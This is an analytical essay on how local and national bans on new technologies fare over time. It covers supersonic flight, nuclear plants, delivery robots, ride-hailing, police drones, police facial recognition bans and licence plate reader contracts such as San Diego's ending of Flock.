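The ban may have kept that group small. The economist Eli Dourado argues that it discouraged investment in supersonic aircraft, especially in quieter designs and in small jets, which need to fly shorter routes over land. His argument is more plausible for small jets, because the ban closed most of their likely American market. He also says that airliners would now fly at four times the speed of sound if they had kept getting faster at their earlier rate, which is hard to believe. The American programme had run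 into high costs before the ban, and nobody built a successor to Concorde even for ocean routes, where supersonic flight was allowed.

Pressure for repeal eventually came from Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company that has not yet carried a passenger. It is developing an airliner called Overture and has built a factory for it in North Carolina. AviationPros reports that the company is eligible for at least $116 million in state and local incentives, partly tied to creating jobs. The leading Senate sponsors of a bill to lift the ban are Budd, from North Carolina, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado.

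In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December. The agency missed that date and published a proposed replacement in July 2026. By then the House of Representatives had passed its version of the bill by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. A Senate committee approved another version later that month. This chronology comes from *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The 1973 rule stays in force until a final rule replaces it.

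The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), an operator would have to show that the boom's pressure at ground level never exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with close to 2 for Concorde. An aircraft can meet the limit by flying high and only moderately faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. The FAA said in 1973 that its concern was the boom rather than the speed, and that such flights might one day be possible. The proposed rule would therefore keep most of the protection the ban was meant to provide.

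Repeal of the supersonic ban has advanced although the immediate gain is tiny. The FAA estimates that industry would save about $1.6 million on applications for flight authorisations, not counting any profit from future airliners. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that Boom first tested its engine core only in November 2026. The chief executive of United Airlines, which has agreed to buy the aircraft, says Boom will miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). But investors care about sales in the 2030s, and no industry stands to lose much money if the ban ends. A seller can evidently get a ban reconsidered well before its product is ready if few people are paying to defend the ban.

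### Piecemeal repeal: new nuclear plants

State limits on new nuclear plants show what happens when a technology loses its buyers and later regains them, though they were not strictly advance bans because the country already had working reactors. California passed the best-known limit in 1976, forbidding new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste, which it still has not done. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, ruling that states may decide whether nuclear power makes economic sense even though the federal government controls reactor safety.

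Other states followed, but for decades the restrictions had little effect. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

Wisconsin lifted its restrictions on new nuclear reactors in 2016, followed by Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Kentucky and West Virginia relied heavily on coal, and supporters of repeal there presented reactors as a possible replacement for ageing coal plants.

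Illinois lifted its 1987 ban on new nuclear plants in two steps. The state had more reactors than any other, and their owner and trade unions wanted more. In 2023 the governor vetoed a bill to lift the ban, objecting that it would allow reactors of any size, and then signed a narrower one that allowed small reactors from 2024. In January 2026 he signed a law that lifted the ban on large reactors too, which reduced the number of states with restrictions from twelve to eleven. Of the remaining laws, Minnesota's prohibits new plants outright, New York's covers only part of the state, and several others require approval from the legislature or the voters.

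Data centres helped the later repeals by giving nuclear power large new customers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. In 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of an existing Illinois reactor for 20 years, and rising demand and electricity bills were prominent in the debate over the state's second law. But the four repeals from Wisconsin to West Virginia came before the boom in generative AI, so data centres seem to have sped up a change that had already begun.

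Buyers can evidently return long after people have stopped thinking about a ban. In 2015, the Illinois ban would have looked like a 28-year success, though it had gone untested for most of that time.

### Conversion into permits: delivery robots

In May 2017 Norman Yee, a member of San Francisco's governing board, proposed banning delivery robots from the city's pavements. A few companies were testing the robots, but the city had no established robot delivery service. Yee worried that the robots, roughly the size of a cool box or a small trolley, might collide with pedestrians, especially older and disabled people.

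The companies and some business groups objected, and that December the board adopted a permit system instead of a ban. It allowed up to three robots per company and nine in the whole city. The robots could go no faster than three miles an hour, could operate only in certain areas with few pedestrians, and had to have a person within 30 feet. The permits allowed testing but not commercial service. Postmates, a delivery company, received the first permit in 2019.

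Nobody can run a delivery business with three robots that each need a human escort, so at first the permit system worked much like the ban Yee had wanted. But it is easier to loosen permit limits than to repeal a ban. A company can ask for twelve robots instead of nine and point to its safety record during the trial, without having to persuade politicians to reverse their position in public. Each increase also gives the company more customers who would object to going back.

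Permits may protect the public for longer than a ban would. A company that can do some business has less to gain from fighting the rules, and officials can keep conditions such as a speed limit after dropping the cap on the number of robots. San Francisco also had little power over what happened elsewhere. Virginia had legalised delivery robots across the state in early 2017, with help from the manufacturer Starship, so companies could develop their machines where they were allowed and return to San Francisco later with a better product.

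### Override: ride-hailing in Austin

Uber and Lyft started operating in Austin, Texas, in 2014 without the city's permission, and the council legalised them that autumn. In December 2015 it voted to require fingerprint checks for drivers. The requirement was a condition on a technology already in use rather than an advance ban, but the dispute shows how an override works.

Uber and Lyft gathered enough signatures to force a referendum and spent more than $8 million on it, while their opponents had very little money. In May 2016 about 56 per cent of voters sided with the council. Both companies left the city two days later. Several smaller services agreed to the fingerprint checks and took over much of the business.

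The companies then turned to the state legislature. Other Texas cities had rules of their own, which gave the companies further reasons to seek a single state law. In May 2017 the governor signed a bill that put ride-hailing under state control, cancelled local rules and did not require fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin at once. Fare and Fasten, two of the services that had replaced them, soon stopped operating there. Both had adapted to the city's rule, as firms do in Coate and Morris's model, but they were too small to protect it.

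Mobilising users had worked for Uber in New York, but in Austin, where the public voted directly, neither that nor campaign spending won the vote. Uber did not need to win, because the Texas legislature could override the result, as it had already done with Denton's fracking ban. More recently, companies have looked to Congress to override state AI laws in a similar way.

To last, a local ban therefore has to keep majority support in the city and either avoid provoking an industry with influence over the state government or have allies in that government. Allies are harder to find for a city whose politics differ from the state's. Liberal Austin had few in a legislature run by conservative Republicans, many of whom objected to city regulation in general.

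### Quiet lapse: police drones

On 4 February 2013 the council of Charlottesville, Virginia, voted 3 to 2 for a resolution that endorsed a two-year statewide moratorium on drones and asked state and federal legislators to keep evidence gathered by drones out of court. The council also promised not to use city drones for the purposes it opposed, such as carrying weapons. Newspapers reported that Charlottesville had become the first American city to ban drones, but the resolution was weaker than a ban. It set no penalty and, unlike an ordinance, did not bind later councils.

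Virginia did adopt a two-year moratorium on most police use of drones that year. Because the moratorium had an end date, nobody had to campaign for its repeal. It expired in July 2015, and the state replaced it with a law that generally required police to get a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies such as searches for missing people. Police could then buy drones under the new rules.

Seattle's police had gone further than Charlottesville's, buying two small drones with a federal grant of about $80,000, but had not yet put them into service. Many residents and some council members learned of the purchase only later. After an angry public meeting, the mayor cancelled the programme on 7 February 2013, three days after the Charlottesville vote, and the police agreed to return the drones to the manufacturer.

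This was a mayor's decision, so another mayor could reverse it without repealing anything. The following month, the council passed a more lasting measure, an ordinance requiring departments to get the council's approval before acquiring drones and other surveillance equipment. Seattle has no permanent ban on police drones, but police who want one have to make their case in public.

Both decisions came when police drones were expensive and unfamiliar and could fly only briefly. Within a few years, consumer models costing about a thousand dollars could do much of the same work, and police elsewhere were using them to find missing people and photograph crash sites. By 2020, more than a thousand American public safety agencies had drones. Seattle's two drones went to the Los Angeles police in 2014. Protests kept them grounded, but the Los Angeles police commission approved a trial with newer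 drones in 2017 and made the programme permanent in 2019.

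## Bans on police facial recognition, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2021, many American councils and a few states banned police facial recognition while their officers made little or no use of it. These bans are the closest local test of how long a ban lasts when it is passed before a technology is in use. Metz, in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*, counted roughly two dozen bans by mid-2022. The table covers twelve of the main ones.

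| Place | Passed | Vote | Police use beforehand | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | 8–1 | Earlier trials | In force, with an exception for phones |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | June 2019 | 11–0 | None known | In force |
| Oakland | July 2019 | Unanimous | None known | In force, later widened |
| California (body cameras only) | October 2019 | Divided | None known | Expired January 2023 |
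| Boston | June 2020 | 13–0 | None known | In force |
| Portland, Maine | August 2020 | Unanimous | None known | In force, made stricter by voters |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | Unanimous | None known | In force |
| Vermont | October 2020 | Part of a wider policing law | Licence-photo searches until 2017 | In force, with an exception for child sexual exploitation |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | Six in favour | Yes, through state police and the FBI | Replaced by rules in 2022 |
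| Minneapolis | February 2021 | Unanimous | Yes, through the county sheriff and the firm Clearview AI | In force |
| Virginia (local and campus police) | Early 2021 | Large bipartisan majority | Yes, in some departments | Replaced by rules in 2022 |
| Maine | June 2021 | Unanimous | Little known | In force, with exceptions from the start |

San Francisco's ban certainly still applies, because it is the subject of a pending lawsuit. For the other places marked "in force", no repeal is known.

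Seven of the twelve bans are still in force, either unchanged or stricter, and two more remain with an added exception. California's expired, and New Orleans and Virginia replaced theirs with rules that permit the technology. More of the bans have lasted than one would expect from news coverage in 2022, such as Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*.

Police usually run facial recognition on a single photograph, often a frame from a security camera. Live facial recognition instead scans everyone who passes a camera and sends an alert when someone resembles a person on a watch list. New Orleans and Virginia lifted their bans only for searches of photographs.

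### New Orleans

For most of 2020, while the New Orleans council worked on a surveillance ordinance, the city denied that its police used facial recognition. In November a local newsroom, The Lens, reported that the Louisiana State Police and the FBI had been running searches for the city's detectives. Emails obtained by the ACLU of Louisiana showed requests going back to 2018 and a standard form for them. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, told the council he had not known about the practice and his department had no policy on it, and asked for time to write one. Councillors Jason Williams and Helena Moreno wanted a ban first and a policy later, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*.

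The ban passed that December with six votes. The Lens recorded one vote against it, while Metz reports that the seventh member was absent.

By 2022 the mayor, LaToya Cantrell, and the police were asking the council to lift the ban. The NOLA Coalition, a group of more than a hundred businesses and civic organisations formed to reduce violent crime, was also asking for this. Williams, who had helped write the ban, was now the district attorney and spoke in favour of the technology. On 21 July the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes, with a supervisor's approval. Moreno opposed the change but missed the vote.

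Two weeks later the council unanimously required police to report on every search. The sponsors had also wanted a judge to approve each search, but the judges objected that they did not know enough about the technology, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

Those reports provide unusually good evidence of what the repeal achieved. *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (Verite News, 2023) reports that police ran 13 searches in the first nine months, and none led to the arrest of a person the software had matched. *'Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist'* (Ng, 2023) covers nearly a full year, in which police made 19 requests and 15 went ahead. Nine of those found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. The first arrest came in September 2023.

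The council did not change its position after these results. Eugene Green, who had introduced the repeal, told Ng that solving one crime in ten years would be enough if nobody abused the technology. JP Morrell, who had voted against repeal, said he would not propose a new ban without the votes to pass it. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters change sides when they learn how a policy affects them personally. The New Orleans councillors learned only that the tool had achieved little, which gave its supporters no strong reason to abandon it.

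### Virginia

In 2021, Virginia barred local and campus police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorised it. According to CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US*, lawmakers passed the ban because police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach had used Clearview AI's software without city leaders' knowledge. The ban took effect that July and ended a year later, when a law sponsored by Democratic state senator Scott Surovell replaced it.

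The new law allows searches in certain situations, but departments must publish yearly reports and find independent evidence before making an arrest. They may use only software that scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy across all demographic groups in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

Surovell also pointed out that Virginia's ban had never covered the state police, who could still run searches for local officers barred from using the software themselves.

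Virginia's 2021 law was a moratorium with a condition, and the legislature met the condition almost at once. Vermont's 2020 ban has the same form, but lawmakers there have authorised only searches in cases of child sexual exploitation. The Virginia law's design made it easy to reverse, but the Vermont case suggests that reversal still depends on someone wanting it.

### Crime, lobbying and police testimony

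Rising crime is the most common explanation for the reversals, and the timing in New Orleans partly fits. The Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Orleans Parish Crime Trends* (2026) gives the number of homicides in 2025 and the percentage change from each earlier year, which together give approximate totals for the earlier years.

| Year | Homicides in New Orleans | Council action on facial recognition |
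|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 124 | None |
| 2020 | 181 | Ban passed in December |
| 2021 | 216 | None |
| 2022 | 279 | Ban lifted in July |
| 2023 | 220 | None |
| 2024 | 145 | None |
| 2025 | 145 | Proposal to allow live use withdrawn |

The police use a narrower definition of murder, but their count also fell, from 266 in 2022 to 121 in 2025, according to PBS's *Violent crime fell in 2025 for a third straight year*. New Orleans had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, more per resident than any other city in the country, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022).

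But homicides had already risen by about 46 per cent in the year the council passed the ban. The difference in 2020 was that a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd that May, and protests followed. Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Metz that the later change was a pendulum swinging from fear of surveillance to fear of crime.

Rising crime is a weaker explanation outside New Orleans. Minneapolis had about twice as many homicides in 2021 as in 2019, and Portland, Oregon, had more than twice as many, yet both kept their bans. New Orleans also did not restore its ban when homicides fell by almost half. Rising crime seems to have given opponents of a ban a good opportunity, which they used only in some places.

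Reuters also named increased lobbying by software developers as a cause. In New Orleans, developers had little to gain directly, because city detectives only sent photographs to the state police, who already had the software. A vendor might still have cared about the example the city set, as CropLife did in Mendocino County. But police officers, the mayor and local businesses were the ones who publicly pressed the council, and the businesses wanted safer streets and didn't sell the software.

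Virginia's accuracy requirement suited established vendors, who could advertise their federal test scores. It may reflect industry influence, but legislators worried about racial bias might have written the same rule.

The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) emphasises police testimony. The association represents companies that sell security technology, so it had an interest in presenting the bans as dangerous. It reports that Sergeant David Barnes told the New Orleans council about a suspected serial rapist whom police had a picture of but could not identify during the ban. They eventually identified him from DNA, after another abduction and rape. Virginia legislators heard about an unsolved murder at a cash machine and about a man accused of a gang assault. An earlier search had helped to clear the man by showing that he was in jail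 at the time.

Politicians find cases like these hard to ignore, and the last one is a reminder that facial recognition can help innocent people too. But nobody can know whether a search would have identified the rapist. The council asked police for data on how useful searches had been before the ban, and police said they had kept none. The results of the 15 searches after the repeal suggest that a typical request would have found nobody.

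### Exceptions, expiry and searches by other agencies

San Francisco's board of supervisors passed the first big-city ban in May 2019. Its police had tested facial recognition between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it at the time, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. The police union sent supporters a form letter opposing the bill. On the day of the vote, however, the supervisors argued about the paperwork that other parts of the ordinance would create and did not debate the ban itself, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, cast the only vote against the ordinance.

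When city departments then listed the technology they owned, they found that the ban made employees' iPhones illegal, even with the feature that recognises the owner's face switched off. The police had also acquired software for searching mug shots without the knowledge of the office of Aaron Peskin, the ban's sponsor, and the police hurried to have it disabled. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) describes both discoveries, citing a Wired investigation.

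The board amended the ban that December without a dissenting vote. City departments may now buy a device with built-in facial recognition if they need it for their work, have looked for alternatives and cannot delete the software. Employees still had to type a passcode to unlock their phones, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019), although the amendment is often described as letting them use their faces. Techdirt worried that the city would find it easier to add other exceptions, particularly after a rise in violent crime. The city has not added an exception for police searches, even though crime became a major political issue there.

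Some San Francisco officers got around the city's ban by asking other agencies to run searches for them. They requested at least five searches between 2019 and 2024, all unsuccessful, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. Some requests went to the police in neighbouring Daly City and others to a regional intelligence centre. Police in Austin, Texas, where the council had restricted the technology in 2020, made 13 such requests. These are small numbers for large cities over several years. Some detectives wanted the technology, but most cases went ahead without it, unless officers made many requests that left no record.

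Enforcement depends on somebody outside the police noticing a violation. San Francisco lets private parties sue if the city does not correct a violation within 30 days of being notified, and recover their legal fees if they win. Secure Justice, a nonprofit, sued in 2024 over the outside searches and other alleged breaches. In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed repealing the fee provision. He argued that it rewarded baseless suits by the same advocates who had helped write the law, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that many police would ignore a law with no means of enforcement, and Peskin said this was the wrong time to weaken limits on government spying, as reported in 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025). Without the fees, a small nonprofit might be unable to afford a case, and the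 ban could lose most of its force even if its wording stayed the same.

San Francisco voters had already loosened the wider surveillance law in March 2024, giving police more freedom to use drones and cameras. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* argues that the ban has since become ineffective. That seems too strong, because although police have many more ways to watch the city than in 2019, there is little evidence that they regularly identify people by their faces.

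California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired after an attempt in the state senate to make it permanent failed in 2022. Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, had announced in 2019 that it would not add the technology to its products. It began a field trial of cameras with facial recognition only in December 2025, with police in Edmonton, Canada, so the ban expired almost three years before the product it was meant to stop reached that stage.

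### Project NOLA

The rules that replaced the New Orleans ban in effect included a new advance ban. Police could use facial recognition to try to identify a person in a photograph, but not as a "surveillance tool" to track people in public. At the time, no large American city was known to have a live facial recognition network. Tampa's police had tried one in 2001, but according to its logs, it never identified anyone in their database.

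Within months, a nonprofit outside the police department was using the technology in New Orleans. Project NOLA, founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has access to about 5,000 cameras, mostly on private property. Some of them could recognise faces by early 2023, and about 200 now can. When one finds a likely match with a person on Lagarde's watch list, the system alerts his staff. Until April 2025, it also sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement.

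In one case, a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde pictures from a city camera. Lagarde searched video for the man's clothing, found clearer footage of his face and used facial recognition to suggest a name. The detective compared the footage with photographs on social media and got a warrant. Lagarde then added the man to the watch list. A few days later, a camera detected him in the French Quarter, and police arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition.

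Project NOLA claims that its facial recognition cameras contributed to at least 34 arrests, a figure nobody outside the organisation can check. Official searches through the state police had led to one arrest by May 2025. Detectives complained that these searches often found nothing and were slow because two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Officers preferred live alerts. None of the cases the Post identified appeared in the reports the police had to give the council.

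Williams, the district attorney, defended the arrangement by comparing Lagarde to a resident who sees a crime through a window and calls the police. The comparison fits an unrequested tip, and the 2020 ban had allowed the city to use facial recognition evidence that no city official had asked for or known about. But it does not fit the phone theft, where a detective supplied the pictures and asked for help. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), law professor Ryan Calo calls the arrangement a "shell game" because it lets police avoid legal duties that apply only to the government.

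The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 because they might violate the ordinance. Kirkpatrick, who had been Oakland's police chief when that city passed its ban, supports live facial recognition and wants New Orleans to run its own system. Two councillors, Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance that would have allowed live use for 49 offences, from murder to purse snatching. It forbade using the data for immigration enforcement, but a new Louisiana law made it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from federal immigration agents (French, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, 2025). This objection did the most to change the debate, and Morrell announced that he would vote no because of it. Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025 (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025).

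The 2022 restrictions therefore remain the law, but they have not stopped the practice. Lagarde says he still sends police "unsolicited" tips, and he continues to serve state and federal agencies, which the city's rules do not bind. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025. A researcher filed a complaint about the emails, but the police department dismissed it, saying that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the network, and he infers from these emails, without later evidence, that the practice continued into 2026.

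Moreno, who co-wrote the 2020 ban, is now mayor. On 31 August 2026 her administration announced that it would not apply for a federal grant that pays for police technology in exchange for help with deportations and other federal priorities (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*). The city made this decision even though it needed the money, but the decision left Project NOLA's cameras in place.

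### Were the bans a success or a mistake?

Civil liberties groups argue that the bans worked and were repealed because police, politicians and business groups lobbied against them. In May 2022 a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center urged New Orleans to keep its ban, saying the technology had shown no effect on crime and was prone to racial bias. The searches after repeal support the claim about crime. As for racial bias, 14 of the 15 searches were for people who were not white, although that reflects whom police were looking for as well as how they used the tool. In 2022 the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jefferson Parish relied on a false match to obtain a warrant for a man in Georgia, who spent about a week in jail.

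If the New Orleans ban was meant to stop official searches, it seems to have worked, since Barnes complained that police had to do without them in some cases. But the ban could not be used to test whether the searches were useless. The most persuasive evidence against the technology came from the year after repeal, when police had to report every result.

Police argue that councils banned a useful tool without having seen it in use. Ferguson compared a match to a tip from the public, which can also identify the wrong person, and argued that officers should treat it as a lead to check. Kirkpatrick has said that facial recognition identified one of the ten men who escaped from the city's jail in May 2025. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, more Americans thought widespread police use of the technology would be good for society than bad, though most did not expect it to reduce crime.

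This argument applies better to Somerville or Oakland than to New Orleans, where police had been requesting searches for at least two years and could have kept records of the results. It is also stronger for live alerts than for searches of photographs. Yet the surviving rules restrict live alerts most consistently. The Security Industry Association counted four states, and at least 19 cities in other states, that explicitly bar police from using them. One of the four states is Virginia, which had lifted its broader ban.

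### Did earlier use predict which bans would last?

In both places that lifted their bans, police were already using facial recognition when the bans passed. These were therefore ordinary bans rather than advance prohibitions, although some of the people who voted for them had only just learned that police were using it. Of the three bans in the table that ended an existing police practice, two have been lifted. Of the other nine, eight are still in force and one expired on schedule.

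A rough calculation shows that this pattern could be due to chance. If earlier use made no difference, any two of the 12 bans would be equally likely to be the ones repealed. Police were already using the technology in three of the 12 places (New Orleans, Minneapolis and Virginia), which form three of the 66 possible pairs. The chance that both repeals would fall among those three places is therefore 3 in 66, or about 5 per cent. But the classification is uncertain. Counting San Francisco's earlier trials as use raises the figure to 9 per cent, and also counting Vermont's old licence-photo searches raises it to 15 per cent. The table also covers only about half of all the bans.

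Minneapolis is the main exception. Its police had used facial recognition and homicides were rising, but the ban stayed. The council had passed it nine months after George Floyd was murdered in the city, and a politician proposing repeal would have faced unusually strong opposition. The county sheriff could also keep using the technology, because a city ordinance does not bind the county.

Police who have never used a technology may have less reason to fight for it. Before Boston's vote, its police commissioner, William Gross, said he was not interested in facial recognition until it was fully reliable. Officers who have used it can describe what they lost, as research on loss aversion would suggest, and they already have the contacts and request forms. But New Orleans also had the country's highest murder rate and an organised business coalition, and either could explain its reversal even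 if earlier use had no effect.

The surviving bans have been tested to some extent, because many police forces now have access to the technology. Clearview AI told Metz that more than 3,100 American agencies were customers. Massachusetts lets police elsewhere in the state request searches, generally with a court order, so officers in Boston and Somerville are doing without searches that neighbouring forces can use. Some places have strengthened their bans since passing them. Voters in Portland, Maine, replaced the council's version with one that lets residents sue, and Oakland extended its ban to other kinds of biometric surveillance.

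This may still have been an easy test of whether bans last. If the results in New Orleans and San Francisco are typical, a police chief who regained the right to search photographs with facial recognition would gain perhaps one arrest a year, which is hardly worth a public fight. Live alerts are more valuable to police, and in the one large American city where somebody offered them, officers used them for two years despite the rule.

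## License plate readers: bans adopted after wide use

A license plate reader is a camera with software that reads the plates of passing cars. American police had used these readers for years before many councils tried to get rid of them. Most councils that banned facial recognition did so when their police were not using it, but a council that restricts plate readers usually has to switch off a working system. If timing affects whether a ban passes or lasts, plate reader bans should have different results from facial recognition bans.

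### How the networks work and how far they spread

*Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) explains that the system records each passing car's plate number and picture, along with the place and time. It can alert police if the plate is on a list of stolen cars. It also keeps records of all other cars, for weeks or months according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA. Police can therefore look up where a car was last Tuesday even if nobody suspected its driver at the time. Although one camera reveals little about a person, several hundred can reveal where they work, worship and see a doctor. Police departments can also share their records, so a detective in one state can search cameras in another.

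Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, built the best-known of these networks. It leases cameras to police, businesses and neighbourhood associations. In 2025 it said it worked in more than 5,000 communities in 49 states, and investors valued it at $7.5 billion. The Atlanta area has about 5,000 plate readers, according to *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026).

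### What turned councils against them

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched Flock's network on behalf of federal immigration agents. Many cities that had promised not to help with deportations now seemed to be doing so through their cameras. Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, cites an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count of more than 55 localities that ended contracts over such concerns in the year to July 2026.

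Flock's system logs searches, which allowed critics to audit its use. Students at Rhode Island College examined the records for Providence. According to a press release from Providence City Council (2026), councillor Sue AnderBois said that outsiders and police had accessed the city's data millions of times, and that many of the organisations involved lacked the required sharing agreements. The count probably overstates the number of separate searches, because a single nationwide search can appear in the log of every city it covers, but this would not explain the missing agreements.

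Other disclosures concerned mistakes and abuse. In Los Angeles, an inspector general found that in two months police investigated 161 people whose cars Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted a police officer on 100 felony charges of misusing Flock's data. Smalley reports both cases, along with abuse by eight officers in DeKalb County, near Atlanta.

### San Diego switches off its cameras twice

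About a decade ago San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras. The city's sustainability department promoted them as a way to study traffic and parking. Police took more than a year to realise that the 3,000 lights contained cameras, and began using the footage in 2018. The system was shut off in 2020 after protests about privacy. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant advocacy group that campaigned against the cameras.

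In 2023 the council approved a new system with 500 cameras and Flock's plate readers. As late as June 2026, it voted to continue the contract. In September the ACLU's local foundation sued the city. In October Stephen Whitburn, a councillor who had repeatedly voted for the readers, turned against them because immigrant families were afraid of them. On 12 November, news broke that police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation.

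Another supporter, Raul Campillo, changed sides that day, which gave opponents six of the nine votes, enough to override a veto. Mayor Todd Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals". He now promised not to use his veto, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a report by the public broadcaster KPBS. On 16 November the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to end the programme. The decision covered both the plate readers and the streetlight cameras (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*).

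By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. The city is having Flock delete the data that police had not already saved as evidence. The company that supplied the cameras will remove them at no charge by 1 February, according to *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026).

Collingridge expected controlling a technology after wide use to be costly and slow, but here it was quick once there were enough votes. One reason is that Flock sells a service, so a city that stops paying has little equipment of its own to write off, and no road or building depends on the cameras. San Diego also reviews its surveillance technology every year, so opponents did not have to get the question onto the agenda. The council president only had to move the review from December to November.

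### Most cities ended a contract, not the technology

A city that ends its contract with Flock can still sign with another company, but a ban on license plate readers rules out every supplier. News reports often call both "banning Flock". The decisions of 2026 range from ending a contract to banning the technology.

| Place | Decision in 2026 | Vote | Could the city still use plate readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
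| Los Angeles | Police declined to renew with Flock (July) | None by the council | Yes, and talks with Flock continued |
| Tempe, Arizona | City shut off its 33 readers (August) | None reported | Yes, but it does not plan to |
| Albany, California | Council rejected a replacement for Flock (September) | 4 against, 1 abstention | Yes, with a new contract |
| San Diego | Council ended the programme (November) | 7–0 | Yes, with new council approval |
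| New Bedford, Massachusetts | Council banned Flock's readers over a veto (November) | 8–3 | Possibly, from another company |
| Providence, Rhode Island | Council passed a ban, and the mayor promised a veto (December) | 9–3 | No, if the ban takes effect |
| Fresno, California | Council replaced Flock with Axon (December) | Unanimous | Yes, it is buying 88 |

Many more local governments have ended plate reader contracts than have banned the technology. By the end of August 2026, 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The count comes from Secure Justice, the nonprofit that sued San Francisco over its facial recognition ban. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes contracts that local governments and other institutions suspended or chose not to renew,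 even if they kept using plate readers. Fresno could therefore count as a city that dropped Flock even though its police are continuing with new cameras.

The 214 are also only about 4 per cent of the 5,000 communities Flock claimed in 2025, although the two counts may not use the same units. Chemello (2026), in *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts*, wrote in October that the pace of cancellations had risen tenfold in a couple of months.

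Albany's council rejected a new contract for license plate readers but did not ban them. Its contract with Flock was about to expire, and the city had received six proposals after looking for suppliers with a record of openness. Police proposed a smaller system from Motorola, with 24 cameras instead of 34. Police chief Greg Galliano said the readers had helped with hit-and-runs and burglaries. Councillor Robin López replied that another agency using Flock had falsely run his plate as a stolen car's. Councillor John Miki wanted police to have good tools but voted no because residents did not trust the companies, or others who might get hold of the data. A later council could approve a new contract by simple majority, without having to repeal a ban.

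Fresno's council heard similar objections after a campaign of almost a year, but voted unanimously for new readers. They were part of a five-year, $26.6 million agreement with Axon that also covered other products, including software that handles non-emergency calls. This presumably makes the readers harder to remove later, because the city would have to renegotiate a much larger deal. The council required the cameras to stay off until it has voted on an ordinance governing their use (Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).

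Tempe's decision went further than most. The city ended its contract and said it would not hire another company (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). But it can abandon that plan more easily than it could repeal a law.

### Providence and New Bedford

Providence's ordinance is the clearest ban in the table. It would forbid the city to use plate readers or contract with companies that use similar technology to locate vehicles. The city has 60 Flock cameras, according to Focal News' *Providence, New Bedford Split Over Flock Camera Bans as Mayors Push Back* (2026). The council first approved the ordinance on 19 November. The ordinance passed its final vote on 3 December without discussion, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers* (2026).

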